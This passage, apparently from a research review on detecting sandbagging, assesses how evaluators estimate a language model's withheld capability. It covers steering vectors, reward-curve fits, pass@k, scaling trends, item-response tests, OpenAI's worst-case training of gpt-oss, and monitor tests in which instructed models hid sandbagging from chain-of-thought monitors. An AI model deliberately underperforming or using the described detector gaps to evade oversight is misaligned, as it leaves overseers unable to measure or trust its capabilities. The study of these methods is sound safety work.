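Evaluators who have correct answers may not need a run in which the model performs well. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) calculate a single vector that makes the correct answers to a set of questions more likely when added to the model's state. Using 40 questions with known answers, they raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the same models without suppression scored 92%. The recovery fraction was (85 − 5) / (92 − 5), or about 0.92.

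Using correct answers reintroduces some risk of teaching the model, but much less than fine-tuning does. For one model, the vector had 3,584 adjustable numbers, while the fine-tuning had about 10 million. In one case, accuracy rose from 4% to 59% with a single labelled question, which is very unlikely to have taught the model school science.

The calculated direction was almost perpendicular to the one found by comparing good and bad runs. A direction that unlocks a skill is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses to suppress it, so finding one doesn't prove that an evaluator understands how the model suppresses the skill. The method also needs an answer key and has been tested only on multiple-choice questions. For a skill that no person has, evaluators may have neither a good run nor a correct answer to work from.

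### Whether both methods could miss the same skill

Suppose a model scores 62% after reinforcement learning, and neither noise nor copied activity raises its score. How strongly this agreement suggests that little capability remains withheld depends on whether the methods tend to fail on the same models. Suppose, with invented rates, that reinforcement learning misses hidden skill in 20% of cases and the internal method misses it in 30%. If the failures are independent, both miss it in 6% of cases. If the internal method fails whenever reinforcement learning does, both miss it in 20%, so the second measurement adds no evidence.

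Reinforcement learning and copying activity may fail in different cases. The first fails when good attempts never appear, and the second when the suppression doesn't lie along a direction the evaluator can find. Noise temporarily raised the performance of Jang and colleagues' programming models, although reinforcement learning had not improved the strongly trained ones. But the copying experiments did not include models that reinforcement learning had failed to improve, so nobody knows how often copying would expose a false plateau.

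Both methods could miss skill in long tasks. Complete successes may be too rare for reinforcement learning to reward, noise may cause an error in one of the many steps, and the suppression may be spread over too many tokens for a fixed edit to remove. A faulty tool or a badly worded prompt would also lower both scores, which would then agree because of the shared set-up.

The two measurements can also agree falsely if the evaluator copies activity from the wrong run. If the model was still holding back in its best attempts from reinforcement learning, copying activity from those attempts may only reproduce the same limited performance. The copied activity should come from elsewhere, such as a harmless task on which independent evidence indicates that the model performs fully.

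Evaluators could first test the whole procedure on a copy of the model that they have trained to hide the skill. If the internal method fails to recover the skill from the copy, then failing to find it in the original model is very weak evidence that it is absent. If the method succeeds, they know that it can undo the suppression they trained in. But a model that learned to hold back in some other way might use a different direction, or no single direction at all.

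## Reward curves, repeated sampling and scaling trends as estimates of a ceiling

Evaluators have to alter the model to add noise or copy internal activity, but they can also estimate a ceiling from scores alone. They can extend a training curve to see where it levels off, give the model hundreds of attempts at each task, or predict its score from the scores of other models. These methods take fairly little extra work because developers already collect many of the numbers. But every score depends on how the model behaved in the test, so each method can give a wrong estimate if the model withholds capability.

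### Fitting a curve to the reward

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study whether the early part of a reinforcement-learning run predicts the rest. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) Their main model had 8 billion parameters and trained on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they gave it 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of the training, and they plotted the average pass rate against the computing power used so far. The points followed an S-shaped curve:

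R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

- *R(C)* is the pass rate after C GPU-hours.
- *R₀* is the pass rate before training.
- *A* is the limit that the curve approaches as computing power grows.
- *C_mid* is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For the standard run, A was 0.610, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. With these values, the model makes half of its gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000.

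In the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the first 1,500, and used it to predict the next 50,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve, which had a limit of 0.645. For Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores well up to 45,000. The limits from three repeats of the standard run varied by at most 0.015, so the team suggests a margin of error of 0.02.

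However, the doubling of computing power makes this test look harder than it was. According to the fitted values, the longest run had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the prediction covered only about the last 5% of the gain. The estimated limit also depended on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law, another common curve, to the same early data, it gave a limit of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything.

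Shorter runs reveal much less about the limit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles and concluded that the limit can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-shaped curve and a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of computing power to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both usually fitted well, even though only the S-shaped curve has a limit. When the runs continued to step 350, the one on mathematics alone followed the line more closely, while the one that also included programming began to level off.

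In the second run, the team fitted the same programming-test scores in two ways. The fitted limit was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such limits don't establish long-run ceilings.

Even a curve that has levelled off may rise again. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports restarting training from an apparent plateau, after which 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. It found that in Craftax, a survival game, the best performance for a given amount of computing power did not follow one simple law throughout training.

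### Why the limit belongs to the recipe

Khatri and colleagues also found that the limit depended on how they trained the model:

| Change | Fitted limit before | Fitted limit after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Longer answers allowed (about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (8 billion parameters to Llama-4 Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

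The first row matters most to an evaluator. The team kept the starting model and the problems the same and changed only the precision of some arithmetic, yet the ceiling rose by 9 points. Someone using the less precise version could have fitted a good curve and still underestimated the model by at least that much, even if the model wasn't sandbagging. The second row is different because a longer answer is a larger budget, and the ceiling depends on the budget. The last row compares two models, which have different ceilings, as expected.

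Not every choice changes the limit. After the team combined the best options into one recipe, undoing them one at a time mostly changed how fast the model approached the limit. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) similarly says that the training data and the quality of the program that checks answers can change the limit, while the number of rollouts and the order of the problems more directly affect speed. Curves from different recipes can also cross, so the recipe that leads early may finish lower. An evaluator should therefore try several recipes and use the highest score any of them reaches.

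A model that holds back can produce an equally convincing curve. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but never use its best methods. It starts at 20% using ordinary methods, and reinforcement learning improves those until the score levels off at 45%. A curve fitted to the first half of the run might correctly predict the second half, and repeated runs might agree to within 2 points. The fitted limit of 45% would correctly describe where this training run levels off, but it would be 35 points below the model's actual ceiling.

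An evaluator might be suspicious of the flat curves from Jang and colleagues' strongly trained programming models, but a curve that rises and then levels off looks like successful training.

The fit can still help decide whether a run stopped too early. If the final score is 44% and the fitted limit is 45%, more training with the same recipe would probably add little. If the fitted limit is 60%, the evaluator should keep training before drawing any conclusion about withheld skill.

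### Counting successes over many attempts

A reward curve usually shows the average success rate, so it can hide problems that the model solves only occasionally. Pass@k makes those problems visible, because one success in k attempts is enough. Estimating it from a single set of k attempts would be noisy, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

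The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a test is the average of pass@k over its problems.

Pass@k is informative only on tasks that are hard to guess. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of about 99%, so a high pass@k on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge would be almost no evidence that the model has that knowledge. Programming tasks are less prone to this problem because guessed code rarely passes every test.

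Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. These are the results for one 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics:

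| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average pass@1 can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

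Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and did not teach new reasoning. They checked that lucky answers didn't explain the result. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that the starting model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On a separate competition test, the starting model solved all 19 problems that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved, plus four others.

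The two later studies that looked for the same pattern in a single model partly agree. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 problems that a model had failed before training and solved afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

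### The case that training adds ability

The best-known reply is *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, which argues that the earlier training runs were too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, using several techniques to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of the starting model.

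Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are right about some tasks. They gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem before and after training on mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base dropped from 27 of 30 problems solved to 25 on a 2024 mathematics competition, and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 competition. These changes are too small to mean much, since three of the four problems involved were solved only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. The change was larger on BoxNet, a test of planning how to move boxes, where the same model rose from 34 of 100 problems solved to 51. Large gains generally appeared where the starting model had solved few of the problems.

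Gemma-3-12B-IT failed one BoxNet puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. By the 3/n bound, its success rate before training was probably below about 0.3%. The training used only mathematics problems, so it never rewarded a solution to this puzzle.

Wider coverage after training doesn't prove that the training created a new skill. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making existing strategies more or less likely can widen or narrow coverage without adding a new one. Shen and colleagues' results with chess models also support a mixed view. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to play, but on hard ones it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent.

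An unchanged total can also include both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some previously unsolved ones solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Gains can also vary over the course of training, as in *Ring-Zero* (2026), where pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing.

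### What this means for the remaining gap

If training narrows a model's range, testing only the final version can understate the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen on mathematics and programming together. Its pass@1 on a set of 377 programming problems rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the number it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 238 to 228, because it lost 22 problems and gained 12. The starting model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 attempts. After training, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow.

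Between them, the two versions solved 238 + 12 = 250 problems, or 66%, compared with 60% for the trained version alone. Part of the increase comes from twice as many attempts. Still, the trained version may be able to recover a lost method with a better prompt or a few demonstrations, so evaluators should test the starting model and several intermediate versions as well as the last one.

If training adds ability, the error goes the other way and the estimate is too low. Yue and colleagues treat the starting model's pass@256 as an upper bound on how well training could make it perform in one attempt. On the new problems in their experiment, the bound was 69.1% and the trained model reached 28.3%, so about 41 points remained. But an evaluator can't rely on this bound. On the BoxNet puzzle, Gemma would have seemed unable, with 256 or even 1,024 attempts, to solve a problem that it later solved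 most of the time.

The budget also affects what the 41 points mean. An attacker who can check answers automatically, for example by running an exploit, can make 256 attempts and keep the one that succeeds, so for them the model already performs at its pass@256 level. An attacker who gets only one attempt at a live target is limited to the pass@1 level, unless further training raises it.

### What repeated sampling cannot find

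Pass@k can detect a model that holds back on most attempts but not all. If a model answers honestly in 1% of its attempts and its honest answers are always right, pass@256 is about 92%, even though the average score is 1%. A large difference between pass@1 and pass@256 is a reason to look more closely, although a task that is merely hard for the model can produce the same difference.

If the chance of an honest attempt is one in a million, however, even pass@1024 is only about 0.1%. Comparing the model before and after training doesn't help either if both versions avoid the behaviour, because neither pass@k curve will show it.

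The sampling settings can make this worse. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. These settings are sensible for measuring ordinary performance. But if an honest answer has to begin with a token that has a 1% probability, and another token has the remaining 99%, the sampler will always discard the 1% token, and no number of attempts will produce the honest answer. Evaluators looking for rare behaviour should also sample at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, although more of the answers will be nonsense.

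### Predicting a score from other models

A scaling trend predicts what a new model should score from the results of other models, such as smaller or earlier ones from the same developer, whereas repeated sampling and reward curves start from the suspect model's own behavior. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists unsuspicious scaling trends among the evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, because a model might have difficulty underperforming by just the amount needed to keep its scores on a smooth curve.

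In an invented example, a developer has five earlier models, each trained with twice the computing power of the one before. They score 20%, 29%, 33%, 44% and 49% on a hacking test. The best straight line through these scores rises by 7.3 points per doubling, so the predicted score for the sixth model is 56.9%. The 95% prediction interval is

predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

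In this formula, n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's position in the series, x̄ is the average position of the earlier ones, and s measures how far their scores scatter around the line. With the models numbered 1 to 6, the square root is √(1 + 1/5 + 9/10), or about 1.45. s is 1.74 points, and t, a multiplier that allows for having so few models, is 3.18. The margin is therefore about 8 points, and the interval runs from 49% to 65%.

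A score of 41% for the new model would be about 16 points below the prediction and well outside the interval. A score of 52% would be unremarkable, but the model could still be withholding up to 13 points if its honest score would have been 65%. Unlike the other two methods, the trend gives the evaluator an estimate of how high the score could plausibly have been. But the estimate assumes that the earlier models weren't withholding capability, that the developer elicited their skills equally well, and that the new model hasn't made a sudden advance.

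The interval's width also depends heavily on how closely the earlier scores follow the line. If they had scattered twice as much around the same line, the interval would have run from about 41% to 73%, and a score of 41% would have been just inside it. An evaluator who checks many tasks should name the sensitive ones in advance, since about one score in twenty will fall outside a 95% interval by chance even when no capability is withheld.

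Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, predict a model's scores from its size, amount of training data and family. They assume that a few underlying abilities, such as mathematics and instruction following, determine the scores on many tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from existing ones, with intervals that narrow as more results for a test become available. An evaluator could leave out a model's score on a sensitive test, predict it from the other tests, and compare the prediction with the actual score.

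A low score on one sensitive task is more suspicious if the model is on trend for similar tasks that it has less reason to fail. For example, a model might write excellent network software but do unusually badly at breaking into networks. It may be sandbagging, or its developer may have removed hacking material from the training data or trained it to refuse. Redwood Research also suggests looking for performance that rises and then falls as models get larger, since a model may need a certain level of ability before it can sandbag.

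### When the trend is unpredictable

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some, so a decline with scale is not by itself a sign of sandbagging. They also trained a neural network on the past results of many models to predict performance. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. That is accurate enough to notice a large shortfall on a familiar test, but the average gives little indication of how large the error might be on one unusual task.

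Redwood Research acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a model that manipulates its own internal activity to fool a detector. Nobody knows how good a model of a given size should be at this, so a model that hid the skill might not raise suspicion. The most dangerous new skills are likely to have the shortest history, so their prediction intervals may be too wide to be useful.

### Looking for a strange pattern of mistakes

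Evaluators can also look for anomalies within a single test. Models usually do better on easy questions than on hard ones, so a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones may be choosing where to fail. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply a method from human testing that gives the probability of passing question j as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))),

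where θ is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If θ is 1 and a_j is 2, the model should pass a question of difficulty −1 about 98% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 12% of the time. The chance that it fails the first and passes the second is only about 0.2%. One such pair could be an accident, but many would be very unlikely.

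The team tested the method by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The method caught 90% of cases where models changed their behaviour on only one category of question, 97% where they changed it only after a trigger phrase, and 35% where they changed it on every question.

The test measured refusals of harmful requests, not skill, and the models were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a scheming model might vary its answers more cleverly. If 1 model in 100 were holding back selectively, the method would raise about 10 false alarms for every model it correctly flagged, so a flag should lead to further elicitation rather than be treated as proof.

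### When a model holds back on everything

A model that holds back evenly on all tasks can look like an honest but weaker model, as Cedar did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A comparison across tasks can't reveal a shortfall that is the same on every task.

Comparing a model with its own earlier results can help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model, and caught 84% of the cases in which the model had changed its behaviour on every question. But this requires an earlier measurement taken when the model was not holding back. A newly trained model has no earlier measurement, and if a model has held back since its first test, its earlier measurements are too low.

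Redwood Research argues that holding back on everything is risky for the model. Underperforming on only a few tasks may create a visible contrast, but a model that underperforms on many has to withstand ordinary training, in which engineers work hard to improve it at useful tasks. This makes uniform sandbagging less likely in a commercial model, because its developer would notice that an expensive new system was no better than the old one. The argument is weaker for skills that developers neither train nor sell, such as evading a monitor, because a model could hold back on all the related tasks without hurting the product.

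A measure taken before the model learns to perform tasks might provide the missing contrast. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a model's loss on ordinary human games, meaning how badly it predicted the next move, predicted its puzzle score after reinforcement learning well. If the same held for large language models, an evaluator could compare a low hacking score with the score expected from the model's loss on ordinary text. The chess models had at most a billion parameters, and the only check outside chess used a single language model of that size trained on mathematical text, so the relationship would first need testing on models and skills closer to those evaluators worry about.

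## OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst harm someone could do with the weights, so it didn't matter whether the training taught the model a new skill or recovered one it already had.

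They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from nothing. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its own most effective training methods on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it was about to release. The study compares several models:

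- *The released model*, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests.
- *A helpful-only version.* Further reinforcement learning rewarded it for complying, until it refused almost nothing. Its general abilities stayed intact.
- *Domain-trained versions.* One had extra training in biology and the other in cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser.
- *OpenAI o3*, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.
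- *Other open models*, namely DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, with no extra training.

### Biology

Refusals made the largest difference. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. The biology-trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, so treating the released model's zero as its ceiling would have been wrong by at least about 20 points.

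Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. The browser is a new tool, so it increases what the model can do rather than revealing skill the model was withholding. Any biological skill that reinforcement learning uncovered or taught would therefore account for only a small part of the improvement. The model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and stayed behind even after training aimed at that weakness.

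The biology-trained model scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where it led by one point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, puts o3 ahead on that test too.

OpenAI argues that o3 is below High and the trained gpt-oss is no better than o3, so gpt-oss is also below High. The comparison between the two models is well supported, at least on these tests. But o3 was not given comparable extra training in biology, so its score is also a lower bound on its capability. If OpenAI underestimated o3, gpt-oss could be weaker than o3 and still be more dangerous than OpenAI thought.

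The team also tried voting, in which many copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question and the most common answer is used. More votes brought no further gain. This shows that voting is of little use to an attacker, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling on the model's capability, because voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A vote among nine attempts is right only 27% of the time, although at least one of the nine is right 99% of the time. Voting would fail in the same way for a model that held back on most attempts.

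The comparison with o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model, is more like the scaling trends in the previous section. The two models had similar general abilities, but OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data in gpt-oss's early training, so the team expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After both models had learned not to refuse, their biology scores were about the same, which means gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general abilities would predict.

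Wallace and colleagues take this to suggest that attackers may not gain much quickly by restoring the missing data. It is also mild evidence against a large withheld skill, since a model that was hiding much of its biology knowledge should have done worse than its sibling. But the comparison includes only one sibling model from the same developer, and the result would look the same if both models had held back equally. Wallace and colleagues also note that training on the removed documents might still raise the score.

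### The other open models

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four outside tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. That lead is meaningful only as an average over all four tests. One test had 101 questions, so a score near 50% on it has a margin of error of about 10 points. According to OpenAI's model card, the browsing software used for DeepSeek's model also introduced some uncertainty. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out too late, but both were competitive with the trained gpt-oss on OpenAI's own tests.

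None of these other models received the training that gpt-oss did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this leads them to underestimate the other models' worst-case capabilities. If the same training had added 5 points to DeepSeek's score, gpt-oss's lead would have disappeared.

Under-eliciting the rival models didn't make OpenAI's release decision less safe. The company wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers something they didn't already have, and better elicitation of the rivals could only have made gpt-oss look less novel. But using the same scores to judge how capable open models were in general is dangerous, because the scores understate what the rivals could do. Comparisons with rivals also can't show that a release is safe in absolute terms. The study warns that a series of releases could each add a little capability and together reach a dangerous level.

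### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the training had little effect. The main test was a set of professional-level hacking challenges in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text. Training seemed to raise the score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, and according to the model card, the cybersecurity-trained version scored 3 points lower than o3.

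The team also tested models on five simulated networks that each require a sequence of steps. No model completed any of them unaided. The model card reports 30 trials for each evaluation and uses pass@12 as its main measure. For a single network, 30 failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 9.5% per attempt, and at that rate pass@12 would be 70%. If the five networks were equally hard, 150 failures would lower the upper bound on pass@12 to about 21%. These results are good evidence that the model wasn't reliable, but they don't show that an attacker who made many attempts would always fail.

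Training on hacking helped little, partly because the released model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily on long tasks, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training on hacking made little difference.

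They then tried several other methods, none of which added more than 4 points. One was to fine-tune gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, much like the earlier check that uses demonstrations to look for skill that reinforcement learning has missed. This would probably have removed a crude lock like those in the password experiments. But it was unlikely to find much more, because the demonstrations came from easier challenges and their source was related to a model only 3 points ahead on the professional ones. Even if gpt-oss had learned everything the forerunner could do, it might have gained only a few points, and a larger hidden skill could have gone undetected.

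Repeated attempts helped more. The team fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 367 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could afford that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

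The formula assumes that the score approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it can't show whether the score would level off below that. If it did, because the model could not solve some challenges at all, the estimate of 367 would be too low. The estimate would be too high if a better method raised p.

### An attacker with a stated budget

The results are evidence about an attacker like the one OpenAI imagined, who uses methods like OpenAI's. Money was probably not the main limit on the estimate. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, so a budget in the millions could buy as much computing power as the original run.

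Data and methods are more likely to have limited the result. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their scaffolding was simple. Better scaffolding alone greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in the Naptime project, and more precise arithmetic raised the limit of Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run. Either kind of improvement could come years after a release, and attackers could apply it to the weights they already had, so the plateau of August 2025 doesn't bound what they could do later.

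The study also assumes that gpt-oss was not deliberately underperforming, and it reports no test of that assumption. The helpful-only version doesn't rule out underperformance, because training a model not to refuse rewards it for answering, and a poor answer can earn that reward.

OpenAI had not trained gpt-oss to make its chain of thought look good, so the transcripts were a relatively promising place to look for signs of holding back. In the hacking tests, the team found failures such as giving up early, guessing and making little use of hints. One would expect these from a model with weak general skills, but also from one deliberately failing without attracting attention. Comparing the transcripts with those from harmless tasks of similar length would help distinguish the two. If the model gave up just as early on ordinary programming, for example, weakness would be the better explanation.

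### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It worked from an early draft of the study, details of the training data and transcripts from a trained version of o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account, and METR removed one reference to the draft at OpenAI's request.

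METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. Several concerned elicitation, including training on material closer to the protocol test and plotting scores against the computing power used to answer. METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table lists 8. The model card gives only combined figures for all the outside reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations adopted and 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

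METR considers five of its urgent items implemented. The sixth, which OpenAI only partly addressed, asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the study as public evidence, because an estimate of the remaining gap matters most when a score is close to a threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how close gpt-oss was. Missing 5 points would have changed the decision if the threshold was 3 points above the trained model's score, but not if it was 20 points above.

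METR put special weight on the protocol test because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The case for keeping o3 below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on this one test. Some reviewers suggested dropping the test from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the others did not.

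### Refusals in later tests

More recent reports treat refusals with more care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives each biology score twice. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer. It also gives an indicative threshold for each test, based on expert performance:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
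|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Protocol errors (ProtocolQA) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper bound on what the model could have scored under the tested conditions if it hadn't refused any questions. This adjustment changes the conclusion on the tacit-knowledge test, where the model refused 16 of the 60 questions, worth almost 27 points. However, the bound doesn't account for deliberately wrong answers. If the model had also missed 6 questions on purpose, its true score with refusals counted as correct would have been 100%, not 90%.

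OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology because it passes three of the four thresholds. This only partly answers METR's complaint. In 2025, OpenAI kept o3 below High even though it passed three of four expert baselines. The two decisions may be consistent, because the tests and baselines have changed, but there is still no published rule for combining the results.

For some harder biological design tests, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only model. It scored 0.35 on one test and 0.45 on another, compared with 0.40 and 0.42 for the released model. OpenAI used the higher score for each test, and the indicative thresholds were 0.60 and 0.75, respectively. Refusals evidently don't explain why GPT-6 Astra fell short on these tests.

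Anthropic reports a similar comparison in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The fully trained model refused to run a simulated influence campaign, while a helpful-only version attempted it but remained well below the skill needed to do so autonomously. Anthropic couldn't have judged the model's skill from the refusal alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the test with a helpful-only version and finds it more capable than Opus 5 but slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. These comparisons remove one known obstacle, refusal, but they don't replace the kind of domain training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, which could also have raised the score of a model that never refused.

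### Tests for sandbagging

OpenAI's September card also reports a test of whether the company would notice a model holding back. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test used in several experiments above, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model then read Astra's chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers on which Astra had held back. It caught nearly all such answers from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

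The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on WMDP. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

The model was following instructions, so the experiment measures its ability rather than its inclination. Astra didn't hide its reasoning when the prompt merely mentioned that someone was monitoring it. Still, the result means a clean chain of thought can't rule out a 16-point gap. OpenAI could also use this set-up to test elicitation, because it knows the honest score and could measure how much of the gap reinforcement learning or a few demonstrations would recover.

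*Sandbagging*, an outside summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from capability tests for sandbagging that nobody had asked for. The final model produced 403 of the transcripts. The other 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology, where refusals would otherwise have confounded the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each transcript for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy.

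How much such a check can establish depends on what share of real cases the grader catches. Suppose it flags nothing in 1,000 transcripts. By the 3/n rule, less than about 0.3% of all transcripts are ones it would flag. But if it catches only 11% of real cases, sandbagging could occur in up to about 2.7% of transcripts, or 27 in 1,000. Sandbagging in 27 transcripts would hardly affect an average score, but it could matter a great deal if all 27 concerned the same dangerous skill.

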